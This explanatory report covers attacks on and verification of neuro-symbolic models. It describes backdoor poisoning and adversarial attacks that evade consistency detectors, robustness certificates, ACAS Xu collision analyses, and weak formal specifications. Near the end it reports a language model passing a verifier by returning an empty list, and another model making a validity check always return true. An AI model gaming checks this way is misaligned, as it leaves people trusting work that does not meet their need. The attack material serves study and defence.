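Marconato and colleagues describe two methods that avoid the restriction. Bears trains an ensemble of five to ten networks and pushes them toward different shortcuts. If some predict a pedestrian where others predict a red light, their average is uncertain about both concepts, but they all make the same prediction for green lights. NeSyDM trains a single network that predicts the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. It did as well as bears or better, both in how closely its confidence matched its accuracy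 and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Neither method corrects the concepts, and an ensemble multiplies the compute needed for training. But developers can use the methods' uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts to label. In tests of the bears method, asking people to label the most uncertain concepts worked better than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's confidence, which is often uninformative.

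## What can an attacker change without breaking a requirement?

An attacker can try to change a right answer into any wrong answer that the requirements permit. One way is an adversarial input, which is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Another is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a chosen signal. Under either attack, an output-constraint layer still guarantees that the output meets the requirements, but the output may no longer be correct.

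### Changing the related labels too

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", and an attacker alters the image so that "bicycle" disappears. If the other two labels remain, the output describes a wheeled vehicle of no known kind, a sign that something is wrong. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, built an attack detector that raises an alarm when a parent label is present and none of its children are.

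They tested it on two photograph collections, Pascal-VOC with 35 labels and NUS-WIDE with 116. Each attack aimed to flip one label the network had assigned, and could change each pixel by at most 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The results below are for a network that explicitly learns which labels occur together. "Caught" means the share of successful attacks the detector flagged.

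| What the attack tried to do | Pascal-VOC: succeeded | Pascal-VOC: caught | NUS-WIDE: succeeded | NUS-WIDE: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one label, ignore the rest | 100% | 71.9% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Change one label, hold the rest fixed | 99.1% | 94.9% | 97.7% | 84.2% |
| Change one label and its relatives, ignore the rest | 100% | 45.0% | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| Change one label and its relatives, hold the rest fixed | 100% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% |

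On Pascal-VOC, the detector caught nearly all the attacks that changed a single label and held the others fixed, but none of those that also removed the labels left without support, such as "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" in the bicycle example. On two other networks, 93.3% to 99.1% of these consistent attacks succeeded, and none were caught. *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (2024), by the same two researchers, extended consistent attacks to models with thousands of labels.

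Even the 94.9% depends on a rule stronger than the usual subclass rules. Those require "vehicle" wherever "bicycle" appears, but they permit a vehicle that is none of the listed kinds, so an attacker could remove "bicycle" alone without breaking them. They do help if an attacker lowers only the score for "vehicle". The layer that raises parents' scores to the level of their children's restores it, so the attacker has to suppress "bicycle" as well.

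A detector of this kind also has to check the base network's output before correction, because the corrected output always meets the requirements. It is useful only where unattacked outputs rarely break them. The ordinary ROAD-R networks broke a requirement in most of their outputs without being attacked, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of an attack on them.

Keeping the constraints secret might help defend against attacks. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, found that logical constraints help to detect adversarial inputs, especially if the attacker doesn't know the constraints. But constraints that state common knowledge, such as that a bicycle is a vehicle, are hard to keep secret, and the driving requirements are part of a public dataset.

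### Which wrong answers can the rules produce?

For some models, researchers can calculate in advance how often an attack can produce a particular wrong answer. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, did this for backdoors. In their tests, the attacker supplies part of the training data and tampers with 10% of the examples, adding a trigger to each image, such as a small patch, and replacing its label. The attacker wants the trained model to give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. In most of the tests, the model's accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to its usual level, so routine testing would not reveal the problem.

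In one task, the model receives a picture of a digit and a second digit as a plain number, and has to return their product. In the neuro-symbolic version, a network classifies the pictured digit and fixed rules multiply the two digits. The attacker can influence how the network classifies a picture containing the trigger, but can't change the second number or the rules.

Suppose the attacker wants the answer 24. If the trigger makes the network read every picture as a 4, the rules return 24 only when the second number is 6. Reading every picture as a 3, 6 or 8 also works for only one second number, so with ten equally likely second numbers, the attack succeeds at most about one time in ten. If the attacker wants 0, the trigger only has to make the network read 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the second number is. An attack aimed at 13 can never succeed, because no two digits multiply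 to 13.

Corallo and colleagues name this ceiling reachability. Write g(z, c) for the answer that the rules give when the network reads z and the trusted part of the input is c. The reachability of a target t is

R(t) = max over z of P(g(z, c) = t)

where the probability is over the values of c in the test data. The bound assumes that the trigger makes the network read the same z each time. It also depends on what the attacker controls. If both digits came from pictures that the attacker could alter, 24 would become fully reachable (as 4 times 6, for example), while 13 would stay out of reach. Corallo and colleagues tested only tasks with one picture.

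The table compares the bound with the success of the patch trigger, averaged over five training runs. The plain network has the same image-reading part but learns the last step instead of applying rules. In the clothing task, the model identifies a garment from a picture and is told what a second item is. The rules require the two to suit the same season and cover different parts of the body. In the driving task, a network predicts 21 concepts from a traffic scene, and rules turn them into actions.

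| Task | Attacker's target | Reachability | Success against rules | Success against plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication | 24 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.807 |
| Multiplication | 13 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.599 |
| Clothing | Bag | 0.812 | 0.816 | 0.999 |
| Clothing | T-shirt | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.994 |
| Driving | Forward | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.979 |
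| Driving | Stop | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| Driving | Forward and stop | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.997 |

Each attack's success rate is close to its bound. The bag attack's rate slightly exceeds its bound, probably because the paper reports one bound per target, while the set of test images that count differs between trained models. The T-shirt attack worked at least 99.7% of the time when the second item was compatible with a T-shirt, and never when it wasn't.

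The driving results are the least reassuring. The rules completely blocked the contradictory command "forward and stop" but gave almost no protection against "forward", the answer an attacker would want at a red light. "Forward" is a legitimate action in some scenes, and the rules have no trusted information for rejecting it in others because the network derives every concept from the attacked image.

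The same limit applies to an output-constraint layer whose requirements mention only the output. Such requirements exclude a given answer either for every input or for none, so the bound is always 0 or 1. For the ROAD-R driving dataset, the bound is 1 for every admissible label set.

The rules also did not stop the network from learning the trigger. Even with 1% of the training data poisoned, the network's internal representations of images containing the trigger formed a separate cluster. The backdoor remains in the network when the rules block its effect, and could work if developers later combined the network with different rules.

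### Attacks that need only a wrong answer

An attacker who doesn't care which wrong answer appears has far more options. Corallo and colleagues tested this by training the models to move each triggered example to the next label in the list. On addition, the patch trigger succeeded 92.6% of the time against the model with rules and 98.4% against the plain network. But a trigger that slightly warped the image succeeded 86.4% of the time against the model with rules and only 55.6% against the plain network. On the driving task, the two kinds of model were about equally vulnerable to all four triggers. On the clothing task, the rules reduced the success rate of the three most reliable triggers from about 98% to between 74% and 78%.

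Requiring correct addition doesn't prevent this attack. If a network reads every triggered digit as one too high, every total is also one too high, so the sum still matches the digits it reports. The only digit that can't be shifted this way is 9, because there is no higher digit.

Multiplication looked much safer. The warping trigger succeeded 0.6% of the time against the network with rules and 83.3% of the time against the plain network. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible products, which makes it harder to learn wrong answers that fit the rules. The test required the attack to move each product to the next label, and no single misreading of a digit does that for every product. The low success rate may therefore reflect that requirement, and an attacker who would accept any wrong product might do better.

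### Are models with rules harder to fool?

For adversarial inputs, the answer depends on the task. In *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) trained plain and neuro-symbolic models with the same basic image or sound network, then attacked both using full knowledge of how the models worked. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the share of that accuracy lost under attack. The ranges cover different settings of the reasoning step.

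| Task | Plain: accuracy | Plain: removed by attack | With rules: accuracy | With rules: removed by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five digits | 28.3% | 99.1% | 96.3–96.8% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Counting 3s and 4s among five digits | 97.5% | 31.4% | 98.1–98.5% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 97.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaves | 86.3% | 60.0% | 80.9–85.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
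| Spoken words | 86.2% | 66.4% | 84.8–87.7% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Pathfinder (tracing lines) | 72.6% | 71.3% | 72.7–73.4% | 97.1–99.0% |

The addition result is striking but not very informative, because the plain network had barely learned the task. Counting is a fairer comparison because both kinds of model were accurate, and the rules still helped a great deal. A plain network has to learn to count as well as to read digits, which gives an attacker more to exploit. The neuro-symbolic models were easier to attack than the plain ones when the rules only connected visible features to a class, as with leaves, or speech sounds to a word.

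In Pathfinder, a model must decide whether a line connects two dots. The neuro-symbolic models predicted where the dots were and which neighbouring points were connected, and rules worked out the answer from these predictions. When Richards and colleagues plotted the predictions, they found a reasoning shortcut: the models produced the right answer by switching a single "dot" on or off, in much the same place for every image. The neuro-symbolic models were as accurate as the plain network, but attacks removed nearly all of their accuracy.

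Richards and colleagues conclude that models with shortcuts are more vulnerable, which is plausible, but one task can't establish it. They had no neuro-symbolic Pathfinder model without a shortcut for comparison, and the leaf and speech models were also easier to attack than plain networks, despite having no reported shortcut. The test does show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, and that inspecting a model's concepts can reveal a problem that its accuracy doesn't.

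Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study models in which a network recognises attributes, such as a traffic sign's colour and shape, and a probabilistic reasoning layer turns them into a class. They prove that an attack can't change the class probabilities by more than it changes the attribute probabilities, assuming that the attributes are independent given the image. The reasoning layer can still pass on the full change, so rules alone may not help.

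A revised reasoning step can correct some errors. A no-entry sign is red, circular and slashed. If an attack makes the network predict blue instead of red, the result matches no sign, and the new method counts it towards the nearest one. When any two classes differ in at least d attributes, the method can tolerate (d − 1)/2 wrong attributes, rounded down. In a test with five digits, where classes differed in at least five attributes, it kept accuracy above 80% under an attack that reduced the original method's accuracy to below 40%.

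But Chen and Zhao obtained this spacing by leaving the combinations in between out of the datasets, and most written requirements don't provide it. The traffic-light rule permits red alone, green alone or neither, and "neither" differs from each of the others by only one label. On real traffic signs, an attack on one attribute also lowered accuracy on the others, probably because the network had learned to rely on attributes that occur together. For example, diamond-shaped signs in the dataset were always white. Both reasoning methods lost some of their advantage over other models as the attacks grew stronger, although training on attacked images restored much of it.

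### What a robustness certificate adds

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to an input, up to a stated size, will alter a model's result. Unlike testing, it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) produced certificates for neural networks and rules together, using 3,143 frames from the ROAD-R videos. One network detected red lights and cars stopped in front, and another chose whether to accelerate or brake. The rules required the car to brake for a red light or a stopped car, and to take exactly one of the two actions. Each certificate proved that the calculated probability of satisfying these rules stayed above 0.5 for every permitted change to the image.

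When each pixel could change by up to 0.00001, 96.8% of test images received a certificate. At 0.0001 the figure was 82.6%, at 0.0005 it was 6.2%, and at 0.001 it was zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. The attacks on photograph labels described above used changes eight times as large. The method deliberately overestimates what a change can do, so an image can fail to receive a certificate even when no attack on it exists.

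To save time, the method by Manginas and colleagues overestimates how much the probability of satisfying the rules can vary. An exact calculation would start from the range that each network output can take, such as 0.3 to 0.4 for "red light". In the worst case, it would have to calculate the probability for every combination of the ends of those ranges, which is 2ⁿ combinations for n outputs. Manginas and colleagues instead treat the networks and rules as one long calculation and pass ranges through it step by step. Suppose there is certainly no red light or stopped car, so the probability of satisfying the rules is the probability of accelerating plus the probability of braking, which is always 1. If braking ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 and accelerating from 0.1 to 0.4, adding the ranges gives 0.7 to 1.3, which contains the true value but is much wider than necessary.

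The fast method took less than a tenth of a second per driving image. An exact tool took an average of 314 seconds to check one image of a handwritten digit, even though it checked only the digit network and no rules. In a test on adding digits, with changes of up to 0.001, the fast method certified 90.6% of sums of two digits and 76.7% of sums of five. A slower method that handled the rules exactly certified 78.3% of the sums of five, so most of the decline came from having more digits to read.

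These driving certificates prove that the networks' predictions keep satisfying the rules, but not that the car keeps making the right decision. If one network fails to detect a red light and the other outputs a decision to accelerate, the predictions satisfy the rules and the image could receive a certificate. Such a certificate would add nothing for a model with an output-constraint layer, because the layer already ensures compliance at every input. It would be more useful to certify that the model's answer doesn't change.

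Rules can also strengthen certificates for answers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) describes a system that uses logical rules to combine predictions from several networks, each of which recognises different things in an input. Its certificates were much stronger than a single network's when an attacker could attack only a few of the networks, but the difference was small when the attacker could attack half of them. The remaining errors are again ones the rules permit. For example, if an attack completely fools the network that recognises gorillas, the rules may not be able to tell a gorilla from an orangutan or a chimpanzee.

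### When the right answer changes inside the certified region

A certificate is itself a proof about a written requirement. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) treats robustness in this way, as a logical constraint on a model. For a classifier f, an input x with true class y and a radius ε, the requirement is:

*For every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε, f(x′) = y.*

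This requirement is correct only if every recognisable image within that distance belongs to class y. If some belong to another class, a model that meets the requirement has to misclassify them.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this defect in a published certificate for a network that reads handwritten digits. The certificate proved that for 87% of test images, the network would give the original label even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can fade part of a stroke and add a faint new one, which can turn a 3 into a 5.

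The researchers altered 100 digits automatically within this limit and asked people to label them. The network gave the original label for 96% of the altered images, roughly as certified, but its labels matched people's on only 63%. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand, and the network's labels matched people's on 12% of those, no better than guessing. The proof contained no mathematical error, but for many images the requirement was wrong because it called for the original label when people saw a different digit.

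Networks that resisted small changes better were more prone to this error. Tramèr and colleagues tested several networks on images that had been altered automatically, by up to 0.3 per pixel, and that most people now labelled differently. A network with no defence agreed with people on 33% of these images, while one trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. That training required the network to keep its label even when the change altered the correct one, so it learned to ignore differences that matter.

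A smaller radius reduces the problem but leaves out changes that the model should withstand. By the usual measures of distance, replacing a small object in a photograph can alter the image less than adding faint noise everywhere, so a radius large enough to cover the noise may also cover the replacement.

A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would itself solve the classification problem. Given one labelled example of each class, a program could classify any new image without the network by finding the nearest example.

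The driving certificates probably avoid this defect, because changing each pixel by an eighth of a brightness step can't turn a red light green. This small radius makes their requirement believable, but it also excludes most of the changes an attacker could make.

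## What do written requirements leave out?

Written requirements leave out facts about the world that a system depends on, and they often leave out part of what people need from it. For example, the requirement behind the robustness certificate for handwritten digits did not account for changes that turn a 3 into a 5. Software engineers encountered this problem decades before anyone built output-constraint layers, and their account applies to learned systems with little change.

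### What a specification needs from the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out that account in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). They separate three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page defines for its students. A requirement, R, expresses what a customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge, K, is what holds in the world whatever the machine does. A specification, S, describes behaviour that engineers can build directly. The engineers have a complete account when

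S, K ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from S and K together. Course slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, name this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

The conditions that an output-constraint layer enforces describe the machine's output, so they belong to S and are not requirements in this sense. "Need" is a clearer word for R.

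Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, works through the example of a lift that must stop a rising car at the right floor. A sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts up another 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification can therefore be "switch the motor off when the sensor comes on", and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets it coast 12 inches instead, it stops nearly four inches too high. The program has still met its specification, because the statement that failed was the one about coasting distance, which belongs to K, the domain knowledge.

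For a self-driving car, the need might be that it never enters a junction on red. A layer can guarantee that the car's software orders a stop whenever the symbol "red light" is true. Meeting the need also depends on the assumptions in K, which are that the symbol is true whenever the light is red and that the brakes stop the car in time. A network that has learned a reasoning shortcut makes the first assumption false, and ice can make the second false.

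Jackson doubts that anyone can make K complete, because any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, likewise reports that validating requirements depends heavily on knowing the field in which the system will work.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson goes further, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". That may be too strong, since Jackson attributes the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to fairly simple programming errors, the kind that verification can catch.

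### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back. Nobody launched a counter-attack. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

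In *The Limits of Correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues that a proof that the software was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers begin with a model of the problem, a simplified picture of which things exist and which of their properties matter. They write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof then shows that anything that follows the program will satisfy the specification. If the model contains missiles but no moon, the program and the specification can both treat every strong echo as a missile, and the proof will succeed.

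Smith wants to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because a correctness proof compares two descriptions with each other, not with the world. Simulation has the same limit, since a simulation of a radar station includes the moon only if somebody added it.

Even in arithmetic, a specification can fail to capture what the programmer intended. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds a rule that neither number may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Smith's example ends there, but 28 and 0.5 would also satisfy the rule. The programmer could require whole numbers greater than 1, but then a prime number such as 7 has no answer, and the specification has to cover that case too.

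The designers can add the moon to the model once they know about it, and Smith agrees that trying to construct a proof often exposes gaps in a model. But he argues that the improved model still leaves things out, as any usable model must. He gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator. A buyer might specify the temperature, power, price and volume, but forget to say that it must not fling projectiles when the door opens. The contract can also demand too much. If it requires the refrigerator to always stay between 3 and 6 degrees, the refrigerator fails as soon as someone unplugs it.

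Parts of the essay are dated, such as Smith's estimate that proofs could cover programs of at most several hundred lines. But the gap between model and world doesn't depend on the length of the program. Smith also describes a dilemma that remains difficult. Human judgement prevented a disaster at Thule, but letting people intervene makes the whole system's behaviour harder to prove, because designers can prove little about people.

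### How the ROAD-R rules were chosen

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, who created the driving dataset ROAD-R, had an advantage over the radar designers because they could compare each rule with thousands of labelled examples. They wrote a first set of requirements by hand, removed the redundant ones, and then used this comparison to select the final 243. Removing redundant rules does not change which outputs are admissible, but the comparison with the labels does, and it shaped the final set in ways that have little to do with whether a rule is true.

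Of the final rules, 214 forbid two labels from occurring together. Another 27 are if-then rules, such as "if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The remaining two require at least one agent (a road user or a traffic light) in every marked box, and at least one location for every agent except traffic lights.

The team left out norms such as "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people break them. This was the right choice for a perception system, which needs to report the people who do. A layer enforcing this norm would have to alter the output "pedestrian crossing away from a crossing" by changing the location or removing the crossing action. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues recall that in March 2018 an Uber test vehicle made no attempt to brake and fatally injured a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street outside a designated crossing. The norm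 could still be useful elsewhere in the car, for instance in predicting where pedestrians are likely to step out, but expressing "should" would take a richer logic than the one the team used.

It is harder to defend the team's decision to drop the rule against moving towards the camera car and away from it at once because faulty labels broke it. The team wanted the rules to match the data and the dataset to stay compatible with earlier versions. Without that rule, a layer that enforces all 243 requirements will accept an output in which one car is approaching and receding at once. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues report that the labels also break the rule that a vehicle cannot be both incoming and outgoing, which they expect any real application to enforce. In a footnote, they call it odd to train a model on data known to be wrong and then correct its outputs for agreeing with that data.

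The team could have corrected the labels instead. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues note that writing the rules took negligible effort compared with labelling the videos, and that rules can help prevent labelling errors.

Comparing the requirements with the labels can also fail to expose a false rule. The 22 videos total roughly three hours, so rare exceptions to a rule could easily be missing from them. For example, one requirement is that a traffic light cannot move, which is false when a lorry is carrying traffic lights to roadworks.

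### Ten properties for a collision-avoidance system

The need is easier to state for aircraft, which must not collide. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks, which together fit into three megabytes, as a possible replacement.

Each network receives the distance and angle to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks is in use.

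In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and used a new solver to try to prove them. Each property requires the scores to meet a certain condition whenever the inputs lie within certain ranges.

| Property | Situation | Condition | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
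| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
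| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previously "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previously "weak right" | "Strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previously "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

The two violated properties led to opposite decisions. For property 8, Katz and colleagues blamed the network and planned to retrain it. For property 2, they report that the behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. As Smith described in 1985, when a proof fails, the mathematics does not show whether the program or the specification is at fault. An output-constraint layer would have enforced property 2 without anyone having to consider whether the property itself was wrong.

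Property 3 is the one that Leino and colleagues chose as their example of a requirement that excludes one advisory without choosing among the other four. It applies when all of these hold:

- The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.
- The angle to the intruder is between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead.
- The intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) would be exactly head-on.
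- The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second.
- The intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score in that case, so even a network that always turned weakly left would comply. Leino and colleagues observe that experts often specify what a classifier should not do and leave the rest to training. That is understandable here, because an expert can be sure that flying straight on is wrong without being sure which turn is best.

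The ranges also cover only about one forty-millionth, by volume, of the inputs for which ACAS Xu should work. They don't even include every head-on approach. Headings run from −π to π, so an intruder at −3.12 radians is as close to head-on as one at 3.12, but the property covers only the one at 3.12.

Property 3 also applies less than a second before the aircraft meet, because at these speeds they close at 1,940 feet per second or more. The permitted angles put them on course to pass within about 150 feet of each other, and even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. If both are at the same height, they will come well within 500 feet of each other, which counts as a near mid-air collision, whatever the network advises. Complying with Property 3 therefore cannot keep those two aircraft apart, though the property may still be a useful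 check on the network.

### What happens when the aircraft move

Each of the ten properties concerns a single output, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories, each of which changes the aircraft's position and so the next input. Katz and colleagues recognised this, and suggested combining their method with others to verify that following the advisories prevents collisions.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks and the aircraft's motion together, in a closed-loop analysis. They supplied the formula's missing K, choosing assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They count it as a collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with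 no vertical separation.

Bak and Tran first round positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that each network behaves like a large but finite table. They then start from every possible collision and work backwards, one second at a time, to find the earlier positions and advisories that could have led there. If every such chain ends before reaching a starting point beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, the rounded system is safe. If one reaches such a point, they replay that encounter on the original networks.

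They usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the replays showed that the original networks had collisions too. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In a more worrying one, an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second had already cleared the path of an intruder coming up from behind at 1,100 feet per second. There would have been no collision without the system, but it told the aircraft to turn right, back into the intruder's path, and about a minute after the start the two were 254 feet apart.

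The inputs in that encounter never fall within the ranges of any of the ten properties, so a layer that enforced all ten would have left every advisory unchanged.

In a third encounter, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to it jumps between −π and π. This changed one of the network's inputs by as much as possible, even though the real positions had barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

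Random testing would rarely reveal such cases. Bak and Tran simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in the original evaluation of the system. Batches averaged about 17 collisions with both aircraft at the same height, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other. The simulations spread positions and speeds evenly over the whole operating range, so these figures are not accident rates. The original evaluation compared the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

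Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system had no collisions when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof does not cover the original networks. It also checks positions only once a second, but two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,000 feet per second each can cross the danger zone in half a second. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, Bak and Tran again found a collision when using the original networks.

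If a system fails even under the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, it has a fault that better sensors or pilots will not remove. Success under those assumptions does not rule out failure with noisy sensors or an intruder that turns. Smith's argument applies to the successful proof, which relates the networks to a model of flight but does not establish how well that model describes real aircraft.

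*Conv-Reluplex* (November 2026) still cited the earlier property proofs as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. The proofs do show that the solver can handle networks of 300 units, which was a considerable advance in 2017, but they are not evidence that the aircraft would stay apart.

### Kinds of omission

Written requirements omit some hazards because nobody thought of them, like the moon at Thule. A rule can mention only what its vocabulary includes, and ROAD-R's ten agents are all people, vehicles or traffic lights. If a network draws a box around a deer, the requirement that every box have an agent forces the layer to choose one of the ten. Adding "deer" to the list would solve that case, but Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that anyone could define all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic.

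Other needs are familiar to everyone but hard to state formally. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. People recognise pedestrians easily, but nobody can write down a condition on pixels that defines one. Jackson finds similar problems in more orderly settings. Airline staff use the word "flight" all day, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight.

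Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while it is moving. This avoids defining a pedestrian and is closer to what people need. The specification still relies on sensors to detect objects and measure distances. It also doesn't distinguish between a child and a drifting plastic bag, so a car could brake dangerously hard for the bag while still meeting the specification.

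Effects over time are often easy to write down, as in "the aircraft never collide", but proving them requires a model of how the world responds to each output. Bak and Tran could use simple equations of motion because their intruder never reacted. Other drivers do react, and Seshia and colleagues warn that models of human behaviour have to cope with great variability. The ROAD-R requirements avoid this problem because they apply to each box in each frame separately. A network could therefore label the same vehicle a car, then a bus, then a car again in successive frames, and every output could be admissible.

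A requirement can become false years after someone checked it because conditions change. The rule that anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist held throughout the ROAD-R videos, but it fails on a street with delivery robots. The new system may itself cause the change. Jackson points out that K must describe the world as it will be once the machine is operating, and that the machine's effects on traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict. If drivers learn that automated cars always give way, they may start to pull out in front of them, and an assumption about other drivers' behavior that was true at the time of the proof will no longer hold.

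The team left out the rule about moving towards and away because it disagreed with the data. They knew the rule, could write it in one line, and had no reason to expect it to become false, so it fits none of the descriptions above.

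## How can a wrong or empty requirement be found before it is trusted?

Developers can find many wrong or empty requirements by examining each one in isolation and then testing it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. Studies of machine-checked software show how well this works. In such software, a program called a verifier accepts code only with a complete proof that the code meets its specification. If accepted code still does the wrong thing, the specification is usually at fault, so researchers can count these errors.

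### A sorting specification that an empty list satisfies

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs that provably meet them. One task was to sort a list of whole numbers and remove the duplicates, so that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3]. Its specification had two conditions:

- For every number x, x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result.
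- The result is in ascending order.

A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and the verifier accepted it. No number is in the empty list, and no number occurs exactly once in it, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x and the condition holds. The empty list is also trivially in order.

The specification allows any selection of the input's values, as long as they are distinct and in order. The task file's example input has six different values, so 2⁶ = 64 outputs satisfy the specification, but only one is right. A correct version would separately require that x is in the result if and only if it is in the input, and that no number occurs more than once in the result.

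This specification came from CLEVER, an earlier benchmark with hand-written specifications, so a person probably introduced the fault. Language models also introduce faults. When Bursuc and colleagues had models translate specifications between programming languages, one of the original specifications left some helper functions undefined. The model filled them with dummy values and made the test for a valid input always return "true".

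The researchers also inspected five randomly chosen solved tasks from each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they may be less common among all tasks than among solved ones.

### Can anything satisfy it?

A specification is satisfiable if every valid input has at least one output that meets all the requirements. An obvious repair of the sorting specification, moving a bracket, is unsatisfiable. The repaired version requires, for every number x, both that x is in the result if and only if it is in the input and that x occurs exactly once in the result. The second condition forces the result to contain every whole number, which no list can do.

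A contradiction of this kind soon comes to light, because nobody can write a program that meets the specification. It is much harder to notice in a precondition, the part of a specification that describes which inputs it covers. The part that describes the output is the postcondition, and the verifier proves that

precondition(x) ⇒ postcondition(x, y)

for every input x and the program's output y. If the precondition is contradictory, for example because it requires the list to be both empty and non-empty, the implication is true for every program.

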